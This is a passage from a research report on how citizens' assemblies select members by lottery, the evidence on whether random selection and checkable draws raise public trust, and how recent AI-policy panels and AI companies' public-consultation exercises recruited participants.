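Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 people in Ireland whether they supported a universal basic income of €200 a week. Everyone then read an invented story in which the decision went against their view. The researchers studied losers because winners tend to call almost any process fair. A third of the stories had no citizens' assembly, a third had an assembly that sided with the reader and was overruled, and a third had one that opposed the reader. Parliament made the final decision in half of the stories, and voters made it by referendum in the other half.

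| Change to the story | Fairness of the process (0 to 10) | Willingness to accept the decision (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an assembly (average) | +0.70 | +0.36 |
| Adding an assembly whose advice prevailed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Adding an assembly whose advice failed | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Holding a referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.47 | +1.15 |

The gain from an assembly was largest when it had recommended something the reader opposed. Most of the gain came from people with little trust in politicians, which is encouraging for conveners who hope to reach sceptics. A referendum produced a larger gain than an assembly, though.

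Ignoring a panel can also do harm. In Flanders in 2020, 3,102 people read mock newspaper articles about how the regional government had decided to spend €10 million on transport. Compared with when the government decided alone, readers rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale when it adopted both proposals from a panel of 50 randomly selected citizens, and 0.64 points less fair when it ignored both. Ignoring the proposals also lowered trust in the government by about a quarter of a point. The Irish and Flemish experiments differed in topic, sample and wording, so it is hard to say why ignoring the panel backfired in only one of them.

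*Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) compared citizens' assemblies with experts, public meetings, written consultations, polls and interest groups, using 2,376 respondents and 42 policy issues. Respondents saw a decision as more legitimate when an assembly had advised on it than when there was no outside advice, but experts and written consultations raised perceived legitimacy more. Advice raised it most among people who disliked the decision, though it did not make them more willing to accept it.

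Descriptions of citizens' assemblies usually mention several attractive features, such as ordinary members, random selection, expert witnesses and long discussions. The gains in these experiments could come from any of these features.

### Choosing the members at random

To test whether the lottery itself matters, researchers must compare a randomly selected panel with one chosen another way. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation?*, found that a mini-public made a decision seem more legitimate than no participation did, but no more legitimate than a process in which citizens selected themselves. An experiment in Northern Ireland, summarised by The Living Library, varied several features of selection and found no overall effect on perceived legitimacy, although individuals' reactions varied.

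The American evidence is similar. It comes from the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel studies a ballot measure and writes a statement to help other voters. According to *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025), Már and Gastil found in 2023 that describing the panel's random selection did not make the panel seem more legitimate.

Yet people do prefer random selection when they can compare it with self-selection. Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, showed 2,039 Germans six pairs of hypothetical panels and asked them to pick the better one in each pair. The panels varied randomly in nine ways, including size, powers, topic and recruitment. Respondents clearly preferred panels chosen by lot to panels of people who had put themselves forward. A similar experiment with 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland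 and Finland found the same preference.

The studies' methods probably explain much of the contrast. In the paired experiments, respondents saw "random selection" and "self-selection" next to each other, after watching a video about panels and reading arguments about their design. Someone who reads about a single panel has nothing to compare it with. People can sincerely prefer a lottery and still give an ordinary panel the same rating whether or not its members were chosen by lottery.

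Outside experiments, people usually hear about one selection method at a time, as in the single description. A public dispute might prompt them to compare methods, because an opponent who accuses the organiser of choosing friends reminds people that panels can be hand-picked. If so, random selection would matter more to public opinion during a controversy than before it, but none of these experiments tested that.

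### Resembling the public

People react more strongly to evidence that a panel is unbalanced. In late 2022, 1,308 people in Ireland read another story about a basic income in which parliament decided against their wishes. Some read that parliament had acted without a panel, and others that a panel had recommended the same decision. The descriptions of the panel included figures comparing it with the population:

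| Description of the panel | Gain in perceived fairness over no panel (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Closely mirrors the population | 0.17 |
| Has 5 percentage points too many graduates | 0.09 |
| Has 5 points too many people who disagree with the reader | 0.08 |
| Has 20 points too many people who disagree with the reader | −0.01 (could be chance) |

A five-point gap halved the benefit of having a panel, and a 20-point gap in opinion eliminated it. A 20-point surplus of graduates reduced the benefit more than a five-point surplus did, but that difference could have been chance. Graduates disliked a surplus of graduates as much as everyone else did, so the objection was not only that people wanted seats for their own side.

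An honest lottery can easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a question and an organiser draws 100 people at random, with no refusals and no quotas. The chance that one side gets at least 55 seats is about 37%. A quota on opinion would prevent this, and the Irish results are a good reason to use one. However, the respondents learned only the panel's final makeup, and did not read that an organiser had sorted volunteers by their views.

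People also seem to trust a panel more when they feel its members are "people like me". In 2019, researchers in Northern Ireland told 1,018 people about a real panel of 49 citizens that had discussed whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom. Respondents rated the panel's members an average of 6.1 out of 10 for similarity to themselves, compared with 2.5 for politicians. Each extra point of similarity went with 0.65 points more support for citizens' assemblies and 0.57 points more willingness to accept this panel's conclusions, after adjusting for age, education, religious background and other factors. The researchers did not vary the panel's membership, so people who already liked citizens' assemblies may instead have been readier to see the members as similar to themselves.

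Respondents there wanted the other group included as well as their own. Unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, rated the importance of including nationalists at 7.8 out of 10, and nationalists rated the importance of including unionists at 7.9. Respondents rated the importance of including politicians at only 4.3.

Simply announcing that a panel is representative seems to achieve much less. Himmelroos and colleagues used a real jury of 33 citizens that advised Finland's environment ministry on climate policy in April 2021. Two months later, 2,992 Finns read one of 16 versions of its story. Half of the versions said only that the jury had 33 members. The others added that the 33 represented the whole population as well as possible by place of residence, age, gender and education. (The researchers meant this as a test of random selection, but the text did not mention a random draw.)

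The extra words had no detectable effect on overall trust, but they did raise two of the six ratings behind it. Belief that such a jury can represent diverse views rose by roughly 0.2 points out of 10, and belief that its statement would influence political decisions rose by roughly 0.3. With six ratings tested, the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. Graham likewise found no noticeable difference when descriptions of an assembly emphasised its representative features.

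The only part of the Finnish story that clearly raised overall trust was an example of the jury's recommendations, which was about making climate-friendly food cheaper. It added about 0.3 points. Himmelroos and colleagues write that reading the example explains over half of the variation in trust, but the figures in their table imply that it explains less than 1%.

The Irish and Finnish results would be consistent if people assume that a citizens' panel is reasonably representative until they hear otherwise. Confirming that assumption would add little to their trust, but contradicting it would do damage. The German survey described earlier fits this explanation because 70% of respondents thought the nutrition assembly reflected a wide range of views, although most had never heard of it. People may also assume that the draw is honest until they hear otherwise. A checkable procedure would then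 do little for a panel's reputation unless somebody alleged fraud, when the organisers could use it to respond.

Some people who doubt panels from the start may be exceptions. An experiment based on Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly found that people who had been neutral about or opposed to mini-publics became more willing to accept the outcome when they learned that the assembly fairly represented groups they belonged to.

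### Being able to check the selection

A selection can be random even if no one can check it, so experiments on random selection provide little evidence about whether people would value a public seed, a numbered list of panels or an auditor's report.

One part of the Finnish experiment comes fairly close to testing this. Half of the respondents read that the ministry had organised the jury, and half read that university researchers had organised it for the ministry. Himmelroos and colleagues expected the second group to trust the jury more, since about 80% of Finns trust universities. They detected no difference, and their figures make an effect of more than about 0.3 points out of 10 unlikely. Bringing in a respected outsider is a common way to address suspicion, but it requires people to trust a different organiser, whereas a checkable draw gives them evidence about what the organiser did.

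Election audits are a better comparison in this respect because they produce evidence about whether a result is right. *Trust in the Count* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments on post-election audits with about 2,000 Americans. Voters' confidence depended more on how officials ran an audit, including who conducted it and how they announced the results, than on whether it found discrepancies.

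This suggests that the choice of auditor could matter a great deal for a citizens' panel. That is slightly worrying, because if the auditor's identity counts for more than the findings, a convener could gain trust from a weak audit by choosing a reassuring auditor. The comparison with elections is also limited, because voters know what an election is and care who won, while most people would have to learn that a panel exists before they could worry about its selection. An election audit also checks the outcome, whereas an audit of a panel's selection doesn't show whether its recommendations are any good.

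Studies of transparency have found mixed results. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2014), in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, tested how people responded to stories about decisions in schools. Openness raised acceptance of the procedure, but decision-makers who met behind closed doors and then carefully justified the result generally did as well as those who let people watch. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, ran similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had small effects on trust in both countries, and some were negative, especially in South Korea.

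These experiments concern openness about decisions, where people may see arguments, compromises and policies they dislike. A lottery record contains none of those, and it is more useful than an open meeting for settling a factual dispute because others can repeat the draw and check whether they get the same panel. The transparency studies therefore give reason to doubt that openness automatically produces trust, but they do not show that a checkable lottery would fail to produce it.

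If describing a panel as representative moves a rating by at most 0.2 or 0.3 points out of 10, a sentence about a randomness beacon will probably not move it more among people who have no particular suspicions. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė claim that people trust random draws because cheating is so difficult. That may be true of people who have thought about cheating, but there is little evidence that the wider public forms its views this way.

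### What can weaken or reverse the effect

People judge a panel partly by whether they like its conclusions. In Goldberg and Bächtiger's experiment, respondents were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to choose a panel whose recommendation matched their own preference. This match and a large membership were the features that mattered most. The topic also mattered, and respondents were least keen on using a panel for cryptocurrency, the more obscure of the two technical topics in the experiment.

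The public in Northern Ireland supported decision-making by a citizens' assembly even when they disliked the decision, according to *Perception of the legitimacy of citizens’ assemblies in deeply divided places*, which combines surveys there with interviews of politicians. But support was lower among people with strong ideological views. These are also the people most likely to campaign against a panel, and perhaps to look for faults in its selection.

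Low awareness is a more basic obstacle, because a procedure cannot reassure people who have never heard of it. In the three-country experiment, 40% of Irish respondents, 45% of Finns and about half of Americans had never heard of mini-publics. Ireland has used them more prominently than most countries, but Germann and colleagues cite a survey there in which about two thirds of voters had heard of the 2016–2018 assembly and only about half could identify core features such as random selection.

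Experiments have every participant read a description of the panel, so they measure the effect on people who have just been told how it was selected. In Germany, however, only between 3% and 4% of the public remembered the nutrition assembly for its random or representative make-up. If knowing about the lottery raised those people's trust by one point out of 10, average trust in the whole population would rise by less than 0.04 points, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

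Some people also distrust the experts who would do the checking. Himmelroos and colleagues describe a study of the citizens' assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia, Canada. Among people with populist attitudes, trust in the assembly was especially closely tied to believing that it included people like themselves. For people without populist attitudes, believing that the members had become experts on the topic mattered. An auditor's report requires more trust in experts than a lottery machine and a list of code numbers do, so it may work best on people who were not very suspicious to begin with.

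More information about how a panel works can even make it seem less legitimate. This happened in Már and Gastil's American experiment when people read that the panel had heard from advocates on both sides of the ballot measure. Some readers may have noticed only that campaigners had addressed the panel, although the organisers presumably saw those hearings as proof of balance.

Disclosure carries a further risk for an honest organiser, because a thorough record will usually contain something embarrassing, and an organiser who publishes it may get lower ratings than one who hides it. The German panel's shortage of highly educated members, for example, was twice the size of the gap that halved the benefit in the Irish experiment. That experiment tested surpluses of graduates, not shortages, but the German shortage would probably have reduced goodwill towards the panel if many people had known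 about it.

Surveys of trust need careful interpretation as a measure of success, because if people learn that a panel is unbalanced and trust it less, the disclosure has worked. A good selection procedure should raise trust in honest panels and lower it in rigged ones. A convener who looks only at average trust will therefore be tempted by procedures that sound impressive but reveal nothing.

### Different audiences want different things

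Almost all of these experiments test members of the general public, most of whom will never open a file of selection records. A public lottery may be the most useful part of the procedure for them, since a presenter could explain one like the Bundestag's to a television audience in a minute. But nobody has shown that watching a lottery makes viewers trust a panel more.

Journalists could film a public draw and check accusations against the published record before repeating them.

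Courts need evidence that bears on a legal rule. In the Connecticut case, the judge needed only a count of potential jurors by town, not a public ceremony. A judge reviewing a citizens' panel would first have to decide whether the law gave anyone a right to a fair selection. If it did, dated records and an examiner's testimony would be more useful than a survey showing that most people thought the draw was fair.

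Legislators may object to giving a citizen panel power, and proof that the lottery was honest would not answer that objection. In Northern Ireland, elected politicians opposed letting a citizens' assembly make decisions because they considered it undemocratic, but were more willing to let it make recommendations, according to *Perception of the legitimacy of citizens’ assemblies in deeply divided places*.

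Committed opponents have a reason to reject any evidence the organiser offers, but that evidence can still limit what they can say in public without looking foolish.

The audiences also influence one another. Few people will rerun a selection program, but many might hear that somebody they trust has done so. A known critic of the panel who said the draw was honest would probably persuade more people than the organiser would. This is consistent with Jaffe and colleagues' finding that it matters who runs an election audit. If critics are more persuasive, a convener should give the records to the people most likely to complain.

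### An experiment that would test auditability

A direct test would hold the panel constant and change only what people learn about the checking of its selection. All respondents would read about the same 100 members, with the same published figures on their age, education and opinions. All would read that the organiser had described the selection as random. The versions would then differ as follows:

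| Version | What respondents read about the selection |
|---|---|
| A. Plain | Nothing further |
| B. Ceremony | A well-known person drew the winning panel on live television, from a list the organiser had prepared in private |
| C. Checkable | The organiser fixed the rules and the list of volunteers in advance, and independent examiners can repeat every step |
| D. Passed | As in C, and an examiner repeated every step and found no fault |
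| E. Repaired | As in C, but an examiner found seven irregular members, and the organiser replaced them by lot before the first meeting |
| F. Failed | As in C, but an examiner found that the organiser had secretly redrawn the panel until it liked the result |

Comparing C with A would show the effect of auditability alone. Comparing D with C would show whether people need somebody to have done the check, and comparing B with C would show how a visible ritual differs in effect from a procedure that can produce evidence. Version E would measure how much trust the organiser loses by disclosing a fault it has corrected. Version F should score far below D; otherwise, people would be responding to the word "examiner" and ignoring the findings. All six texts should be about equally long, padded with neutral details about the venue or timetable, so that a difference in length is not mistaken for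 an effect of the content.

Half of the respondents in each version would then read an accusation from an opponent of the panel that the organiser had packed it with friends. This would test whether checkable selection matters mainly once there is a dispute. The researchers should also ask respondents for their own opinion at the start, then randomly vary whether the panel's recommendation matches it. That would show whether evidence of an honest draw has any effect on people who dislike the recommendation.

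The questions afterwards should keep the different meanings of credibility apart:

- How likely is it that the organiser followed the announced rules?
- How closely does the panel resemble the public?
- How much weight should the government give to its advice?
- How fair was the process, and how willing are you to accept a decision based on it?

Auditability should affect answers to the first question. It should not affect answers to the second, which serves as a check because everyone has seen the same figures on the panel's membership. If version D raised the answers to the second question, people would be reading more into the audit than it can support. The researchers could also offer a link to the selection records, count how many people open it, and ask two weeks later what respondents remember. In the Irish experiment on unbalanced panels, only 67% correctly identified the exact version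 they had read a few minutes earlier.

The sample would have to be large. The Finnish results suggest that the effect might be about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is roughly 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

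people in each version. With *d* = 0.1 this gives about 1,570 per version and 9,400 in total, which is three times the size of the Finnish study. With half of each group reading the accusation, the same sample could detect whether the accusation changed the effect of auditability by 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers with less money should drop versions E and F before they shrink the groups. A null result from 200 people per version would be uninformative.

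A study of an invented panel can include a failed audit, but people may care more about a real panel. Sipma and Jacobs designed an experiment around the actual Dutch climate assembly in *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and Perceived Legitimacy*. They vary what people learn about how well the assembly's members matched the population on demographics and on opinion, and a control group gets no extra information. A convener whose selection procedure can be checked could add versions A to D to a study like that, as long as each version was true of the panel.

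An organiser could run a cheaper field test using the invitation letters. If 20,000 letters are being sent, a random half could include a short paragraph explaining how outsiders will be able to check the draw. If about 4% of people normally volunteer, the organiser would have a good chance of detecting a change of 0.8 percentage points. The test would show whether the explanation brings in more volunteers, and a question on the registration form could show whether the additional volunteers usually distrust the government. It would not measure trust among people outside the panel.

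Researchers would need a different test for journalists, parliamentary staff and campaigners, because there are too few of them for a large survey and they might read the records. Researchers could give each person two selection files, one clean and one with a planted fault, such as a changed quota or an unexplained replacement. They would record who found the fault, how long it took, and what each person would be prepared to write or say about the panel. Participants should write down what evidence would satisfy them before they open the files. The researchers could then identify anyone who rejected the panel even though the clean file contained the evidence they had asked for.

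## How have panels on AI chosen their members so far?

Since 2024 a government, a state parliament, a county and a university have each backed a panel on AI that recruited its members through letters sent at random. Accounts of all four describe the selection as random, but none mentions a public seed or a numbered list of possible panels like the Bundestag's, so outsiders have largely had to trust that the final draw was random. AI companies have consulted many more people, including large numbers of their own users.

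Belgium convened its panel in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Democracy Technologies described it as the first citizens' assembly on AI at EU level. In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. It published the results in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, followed in April 2026 with an assembly on how digital technology and AI could help people live independently in old age. In May 2026 residents of Snohomish County, near Seattle, began discussing how their county government should use AI.

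| | Belgian EU presidency | EPFL, Switzerland | North Rhine-Westphalia | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | February to April 2024 | November 2025 | April to June 2026 | May to June 2026 |
| Convener | Belgian government | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | State parliament | County council, with the non-profit Civic Genius |
| Funder | – | EPFL AI Center and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz | State parliament, as the client | Five foundations |
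| Sampling frame | – | Addresses from the Federal Statistical Office | Population registers of 20 municipalities | Voter file and tax records, plus letters through social services |
| Invited | 16,200 | 7,000 | 5,000 | About 15,250 |
| Volunteered | Over 1,000 (6%) | 177 (2.5%) | 376 (7.5%) | – |
| Panel | 60 | 40 | 80 planned, 78 served | 40 planned, 32 started, 29 finished |
| Quotas or targets | One third aged 16 to 24, others not named | Age, sex, education, political position | Age, gender, education, region, size of municipality | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, place of residence |
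| Final draw | Stratified sampling | Weighted random draw | Random, method not described | Random draw with a program called Panel |

(A dash marks a point that the press reports and organisers' pages leave out. Official records may cover it, especially for the Belgian and German panels.)

About 65 Brussels residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 to discuss responsible and sustainable digital technology, a broader subject than AI (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). The Brussels region and its environment agency convened the meeting as the fourth round of a standing climate assembly. Campaigners such as Citizens' Track on AI want many more assemblies, including global ones, but were still working on the design in September 2026.

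### Who got a letter

The German organisers used a smaller version of the Bundestag's two-step method, and the nexus Institute worked on both. According to the nexus Institute's *citizens assembly on intergenerational public services*, they drew 20 municipalities at random, balanced by district and size, and then picked 5,000 people from those municipalities' registers. Using 20 places instead of the Bundestag's 84 saves a lot of paperwork, but the panel comes from fewer communities. Each municipality supplied about four members on average. Mehr Demokratie, a group that campaigns for more citizen participation, quotes three members in *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, and two of them live in the same small town, Warstein.

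Neither organisation says whether larger municipalities were more likely to be drawn or how many letters each municipality received, so readers cannot tell whether every resident had the same chance of being invited.

Snohomish County's sampling frame had more obvious gaps. Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters using the voter file and tax records, and hand-delivered about 250 more to social service organisations and care providers, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Someone who owns a house and votes could be on both lists, which would double their chance of a letter unless the organisers removed duplicates. A renter without US citizenship cannot be on the voter file, and may also have been missed by the tax records if those letters went to the property's owner instead of the property.

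Delivering some letters by hand made sense as a way to reach people with no permanent address, whom both lists would probably miss. But somebody at each organisation presumably decided who received one, so these recipients were not chosen at random. These were under 2% of the letters, so they could hardly have biased a panel on how county staff should use AI. An organiser of a more contested panel would need to record who handed out such letters and to whom.

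EPFL used official addresses, yet eight of the panel's 40 members came from the canton of Jura and nine from Vaud, which has more than ten times as many residents. EPFL AI Center advises caution in reading these figures, because a few refusals and replacements can shift the balance of such a small group.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain this. Jura has about 3% of the population of French-speaking Switzerland, so it would have received about 240 of the 7,000 letters if they had been sent in proportion to population. At the average rate of volunteering, those letters would have produced six volunteers, fewer than the eight people from Jura who served. Vaud has well over a third of the region's population but supplied only 17% of the people who answered the letter.

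Both figures would make sense if the Statistical Office had sent roughly 1,000 letters to each of the seven cantons or parts of cantons. Someone in Jura would then have been about 11 times as likely to be invited as someone in Vaud. Switzerland often gives small cantons extra weight, so this could have been a deliberate and reasonable choice, but the report does not mention it. A table of letters per canton would show whether the letters were divided this way.

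### From volunteers to members

EPFL's letter asked people to fill in an online survey about AI and, at the end of the process, to say whether they would give up four days for the assembly. This produced unusually good evidence of self-selection, because the organisers could compare the volunteers with people who had answered the survey but did not volunteer:

| | Everyone who answered (734) | Volunteers (177) | Panel (40) |
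|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| From Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Politically right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Nine in ten people ignored the letter, so the survey respondents had already selected themselves once. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about it. The first column therefore does not represent the public, and the true gap between volunteers and the public could be larger than the table shows.

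To correct the imbalance, the organisers used a weighted random draw. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, then gave each volunteer a selection probability that would bring the panel as close as possible to all the targets. About 17% of the university-educated volunteers ended up on the panel, compared with 28% of the others.

Unlike the algorithms described earlier, which only pick panels that meet every quota, a weighted draw matches its targets on average, so a particular draw can miss them. If the target for members with university-level education were 15 seats and the program used only the weights, the number of such members would be off by three or more in roughly a third of draws.

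A draw that misses its targets can also hide manipulation, because it gives the organiser a legitimate reason to draw again, and outsiders cannot tell that redraw from one made to remove an unwelcome member. Organisers who use weights should therefore announce beforehand how far a panel may stray from its targets before they redraw, and should publish every draw. EPFL's report describes a single initial draw, with replacements chosen at random from the remaining volunteers by the same principle, but outsiders cannot confirm either point.

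The targets are also unclear. The organisers based them on population statistics "and the available responses", which suggests that they set at least some of them after seeing who had replied. The report's introduction lists canton among the characteristics they tried to balance, but the detailed description of the draw omits it. None of this looks like bad faith, but someone who disliked the assembly's proposal for a levy on companies whose AI destroys jobs could have questioned the selection on these points.

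Belgium's organisers deliberately gave young people more seats than their share of the population. Democracy Technologies reports that the organisers used stratified sampling, dividing volunteers into groups and drawing from each, so that the 60 members would represent the whole population. They also reserved a third of the seats for people aged 16 to 24, partly because they expected AI to affect the young most. If every age from 16 to 80 were equally common, that group would have had about eight seats instead of 20. There is a case for giving more seats to those with the most at stake, but such a panel is not a small copy of the public, and the organisers should not describe it as one.

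The parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia asked for more than the usual quotas. Its resolution of January 2025 required the selection to take account of living situations, and named shift workers and single parents as examples. According to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*, the parliament approved the assembly's topic almost 11 months later, on 18 December 2025. Setting the requirements before the topic is good practice, because nobody could have tailored them to a dispute about AI. But neither shift work nor single parenthood is on nexus's list of selection criteria, and no published figures show how many shift workers or single parents took part.

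Mehr Demokratie notes that many members of the German assembly had worked in health care or looked after relatives. Such people have an obvious reason to accept an invitation to discuss old age and care, and they also know a lot about the subject. The organisers set no quota for this experience, so it is unclear whether carers were more common on the panel than among the public.

### Why Snohomish County's assembly has both 29 and 40 members

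The organisers of the Snohomish County assembly planned in January 2026 for about 40 members, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, a page from the National Civic League, Civic Genius's parent organisation, states that 40 residents began work on the weekend of 2 May. But *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), from the local radio station KNKX, whose reporter spoke to the assembly, gives the number as 29.

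Barrett and Greene report that the organisers assembled a group of 40, of whom 32 turned up on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. Their article is not an independent source, because it was sponsored by Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly. However, the company had no evident reason to understate attendance.

The voting results also support the lower figure. A recommendation needed 80% of the votes to pass, and KNKX reports that one failed with 79%. If 29 people voted, 23 votes in favour would be 79.3%. With 32 or 40 voters, no number of votes in favour would round to 79%.

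That recommendation was for the county to use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job. If all 29 members voted, it fell one vote short of the 80% it needed. With all 40 members present, it would have needed support from at least nine of the 11 who were missing, so their absence did not necessarily change the result. But when the margin is one vote, the result can depend on who drops out and whether anyone replaces them.

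The assembly lost more than a quarter of its intended members, most of them before the first session. Assos and colleagues found that dropouts in other North American assemblies tend to come disproportionately from groups that are already hard to recruit. The organisers paid members $500 and provided childcare, which should have helped. None of the accounts mentions replacements or breaks down the final 29 by the characteristics used in the draw. Months later, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for a November 2026 event, still described 40 residents deliberating over three weekends. A published attendance list with code numbers would have prevented the confusion.

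### How AI companies have recruited

Companies have mostly worked on a larger scale and further from sortition. Landemore, who advised one of OpenAI's programmes, describes several of their exercises:

| Exercise | Participants | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, with Stanford University (2022) | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Not described |
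| Meta's two forums on generative AI (2023 and 2024) | More than 1,000 people each time, in several countries | Not described |
| Anthropic's public input project, with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Not described |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI (2023) | 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants | Teams applied for grants |
| Anthropic's interviews (2025) | Nearly 81,000 users of its Claude model in 159 countries | Users answered an AI interviewer |

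Meta's forums came closest to a citizens' assembly, because participants discussed the questions with each other in small online groups. In Anthropic's 2023 project, members of the public proposed and judged principles for an AI model to follow. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues call this group a roughly representative microcosm of the American public in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025). But a sample can match the census without anyone having been drawn by lot, so size and demographic balance are not enough to count either Meta's forums or Anthropic's project as sortition.

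OpenAI's programme gave grants to teams to build and test ways of consulting the public. Each team had to find its own participants, and OpenAI did not select a panel of citizens itself. The way it awarded the grants therefore does not show how representative the participants were. Landemore concludes that the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

Anthropic's later exercise was 80 times the size of its 2023 project but less representative of the public. Its AI interviewer asked Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, and nearly 81,000 replied within a week. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and some outside experts, but not from the public.

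Companies need to take more care than universities when recruiting panels, because the public trusts them less. In EPFL's survey, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about 2% for social media companies such as Meta. The respondents had just answered a letter from a university, so they may have trusted universities more than most people do, and the question was about developing and using AI, not running panels.

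### Residents and users are different publics

A panel drawn from a product's users, unlike one drawn from all the residents of a place, leaves out people who avoid the product, cannot afford it or have never heard of it. For AI products, that excludes many people, and whether people use AI is closely tied to their opinion of it. In EPFL's survey, about 30% of respondents had not used ChatGPT or a similar assistant in the past year. The real share of non-users was probably higher, since people who felt unfamiliar with AI had less reason to answer.

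Surveying more users does not correct for leaving out non-users. Suppose that 70% of the public use chatbots, and that 40% of users and 70% of non-users want strict rules. Overall, 49% of the public would then want them. A perfectly random sample of 81,000 users would put support at 40%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is nine points below the public's actual level. A random sample of 100 residents would have a margin of error of about 10 points, but repeated samples would average 49%. In real surveys, users also choose whether to answer, which can bias the results further.

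Snohomish County's assembly included people whom a panel of AI users would probably have missed. One member, who works at an elementary school, told KNKX that she joined because she was "very against AI", and others wanted the county not to use it at all. The assembly also included a software engineer who used AI every day. Members on both sides reported that the discussions had broadened their views.

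AI also affects people who don't use it directly. Snohomish County's emergency operators use a tool called Cora to help them decide what to ask callers. People who call about a heart attack have no account with Cora's maker, so they wouldn't be on a list of its customers, but most of them would be on a list of county residents.

Users are the right people to consult on questions that mainly concern them, such as harassment in a virtual reality service or many choices about how a chatbot words its answers. Rules on data centres, job losses or dangerous capabilities affect everyone, so a company that consults only its users about them has asked the wrong group, however carefully it draws the sample.

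Outsiders can check a frame of residents more easily than a frame of chatbot users. Anyone can compare the invitations for a panel of residents with census totals for age, sex and district, and doing so could have revealed the missing Hartford jurors. No census covers a chatbot's users, and only the company knows who they are, so an outside auditor would need access to its records to check anything. Even the company may not know when one person has three accounts or a family shares one.

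### What outsiders could have checked

For the public panels, the published accounts make it possible to check the outcome of the selection better than the selection itself:

| Panel | What the published accounts let outsiders examine | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Response rate, panel size, share of young members | Source of the addresses, full quotas, record of the draw |
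| EPFL | Response rate, makeup of the volunteers and the panel | Letters per canton, numerical targets, weights, program and seed, log of replacements |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Response rate, panel size, names of the criteria | List of municipalities and how the organisers drew them, quota numbers, method and record of the final draw |
| Snohomish County | Number of letters, sources of addresses, attendance | Number of volunteers, quota numbers, Panel's settings and seed, record of who dropped out |

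Some of these records may exist in official reports, and the German parliament arranged for researchers to monitor its assembly. EPFL published the most useful information about who volunteered and who served. The organisers deserve credit for publishing enough to reveal the strange distribution among cantons, but they did not publish enough for anyone to repeat the draw. The hash, public seed and auditor described earlier would have made that possible, with perhaps a day's work at a computing institute.

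The Herald reported in January 2026 that Snohomish County's panel would open its meetings and materials to the public and that an expert group, the Federation for Innovation in Democracy, would independently evaluate the process. The same group would also give technical assistance and, according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, advise on the design. An evaluator who helped to design a process has some reason to approve of it. This conflict of interest is milder than the one in Ireland, where RED C audited its own recruiters, but a separate examiner for the selection records would avoid it.

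So far the stakes have been low enough that people could simply trust the selection. All four public panels gave advice that the authorities could decline, although Snohomish's council was expected to explain which proposals it would not adopt. Ovadya and colleagues rank democratic processes by how much power they receive, from informing a decision to making binding ones and eventually deciding when new processes should begin. They warn that giving a process more power is risky if it is unrepresentative or easy for adversaries to exploit, and they want its records to be understandable to people who did not take part. By that standard, these panels' published selection records are adequate for advice on care chatbots or county emails, but not detailed enough for a decision that a large company would fight.

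## How could industry contest or influence who is in the pool?

A company that stands to lose money from a panel's advice can attack the panel's membership to make the advice easier to ignore, or try to arrange a membership that suits it. Organisers need different evidence in each case. If a company alleges that the organiser packed the pool with critics of AI, the organiser can answer with selection records showing where the addresses came from, how many people in each area got a letter and when the organiser published the rules.

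Those records are much less useful against capture. A company could persuade the convener to invite only chatbot users, or to reject anyone who has ever signed a petition about AI. Nobody would then have to break a rule, so every hash would match and the lottery would be honest. To detect this, outsiders need to know who proposed each rule, who paid the recruiter and who else the recruiter works for.

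No AI company or trade body appears to have publicly contested a panel's pool so far. It is only a prediction that companies will do so once a panel threatens their income. The closest precedents are disputes over drink containers in Australia and farming in India, and neither was mainly an industry complaint about who the jurors were.

### The packaging industry walks out in New South Wales

In 2000 the environment minister of New South Wales commissioned Stuart White, of the University of Technology Sydney, to review whether the state should require refundable deposits on drink containers. Environmental groups and most local councils wanted deposits, while the beverage and packaging industries opposed them. White's team ran a citizens' jury as part of the review.

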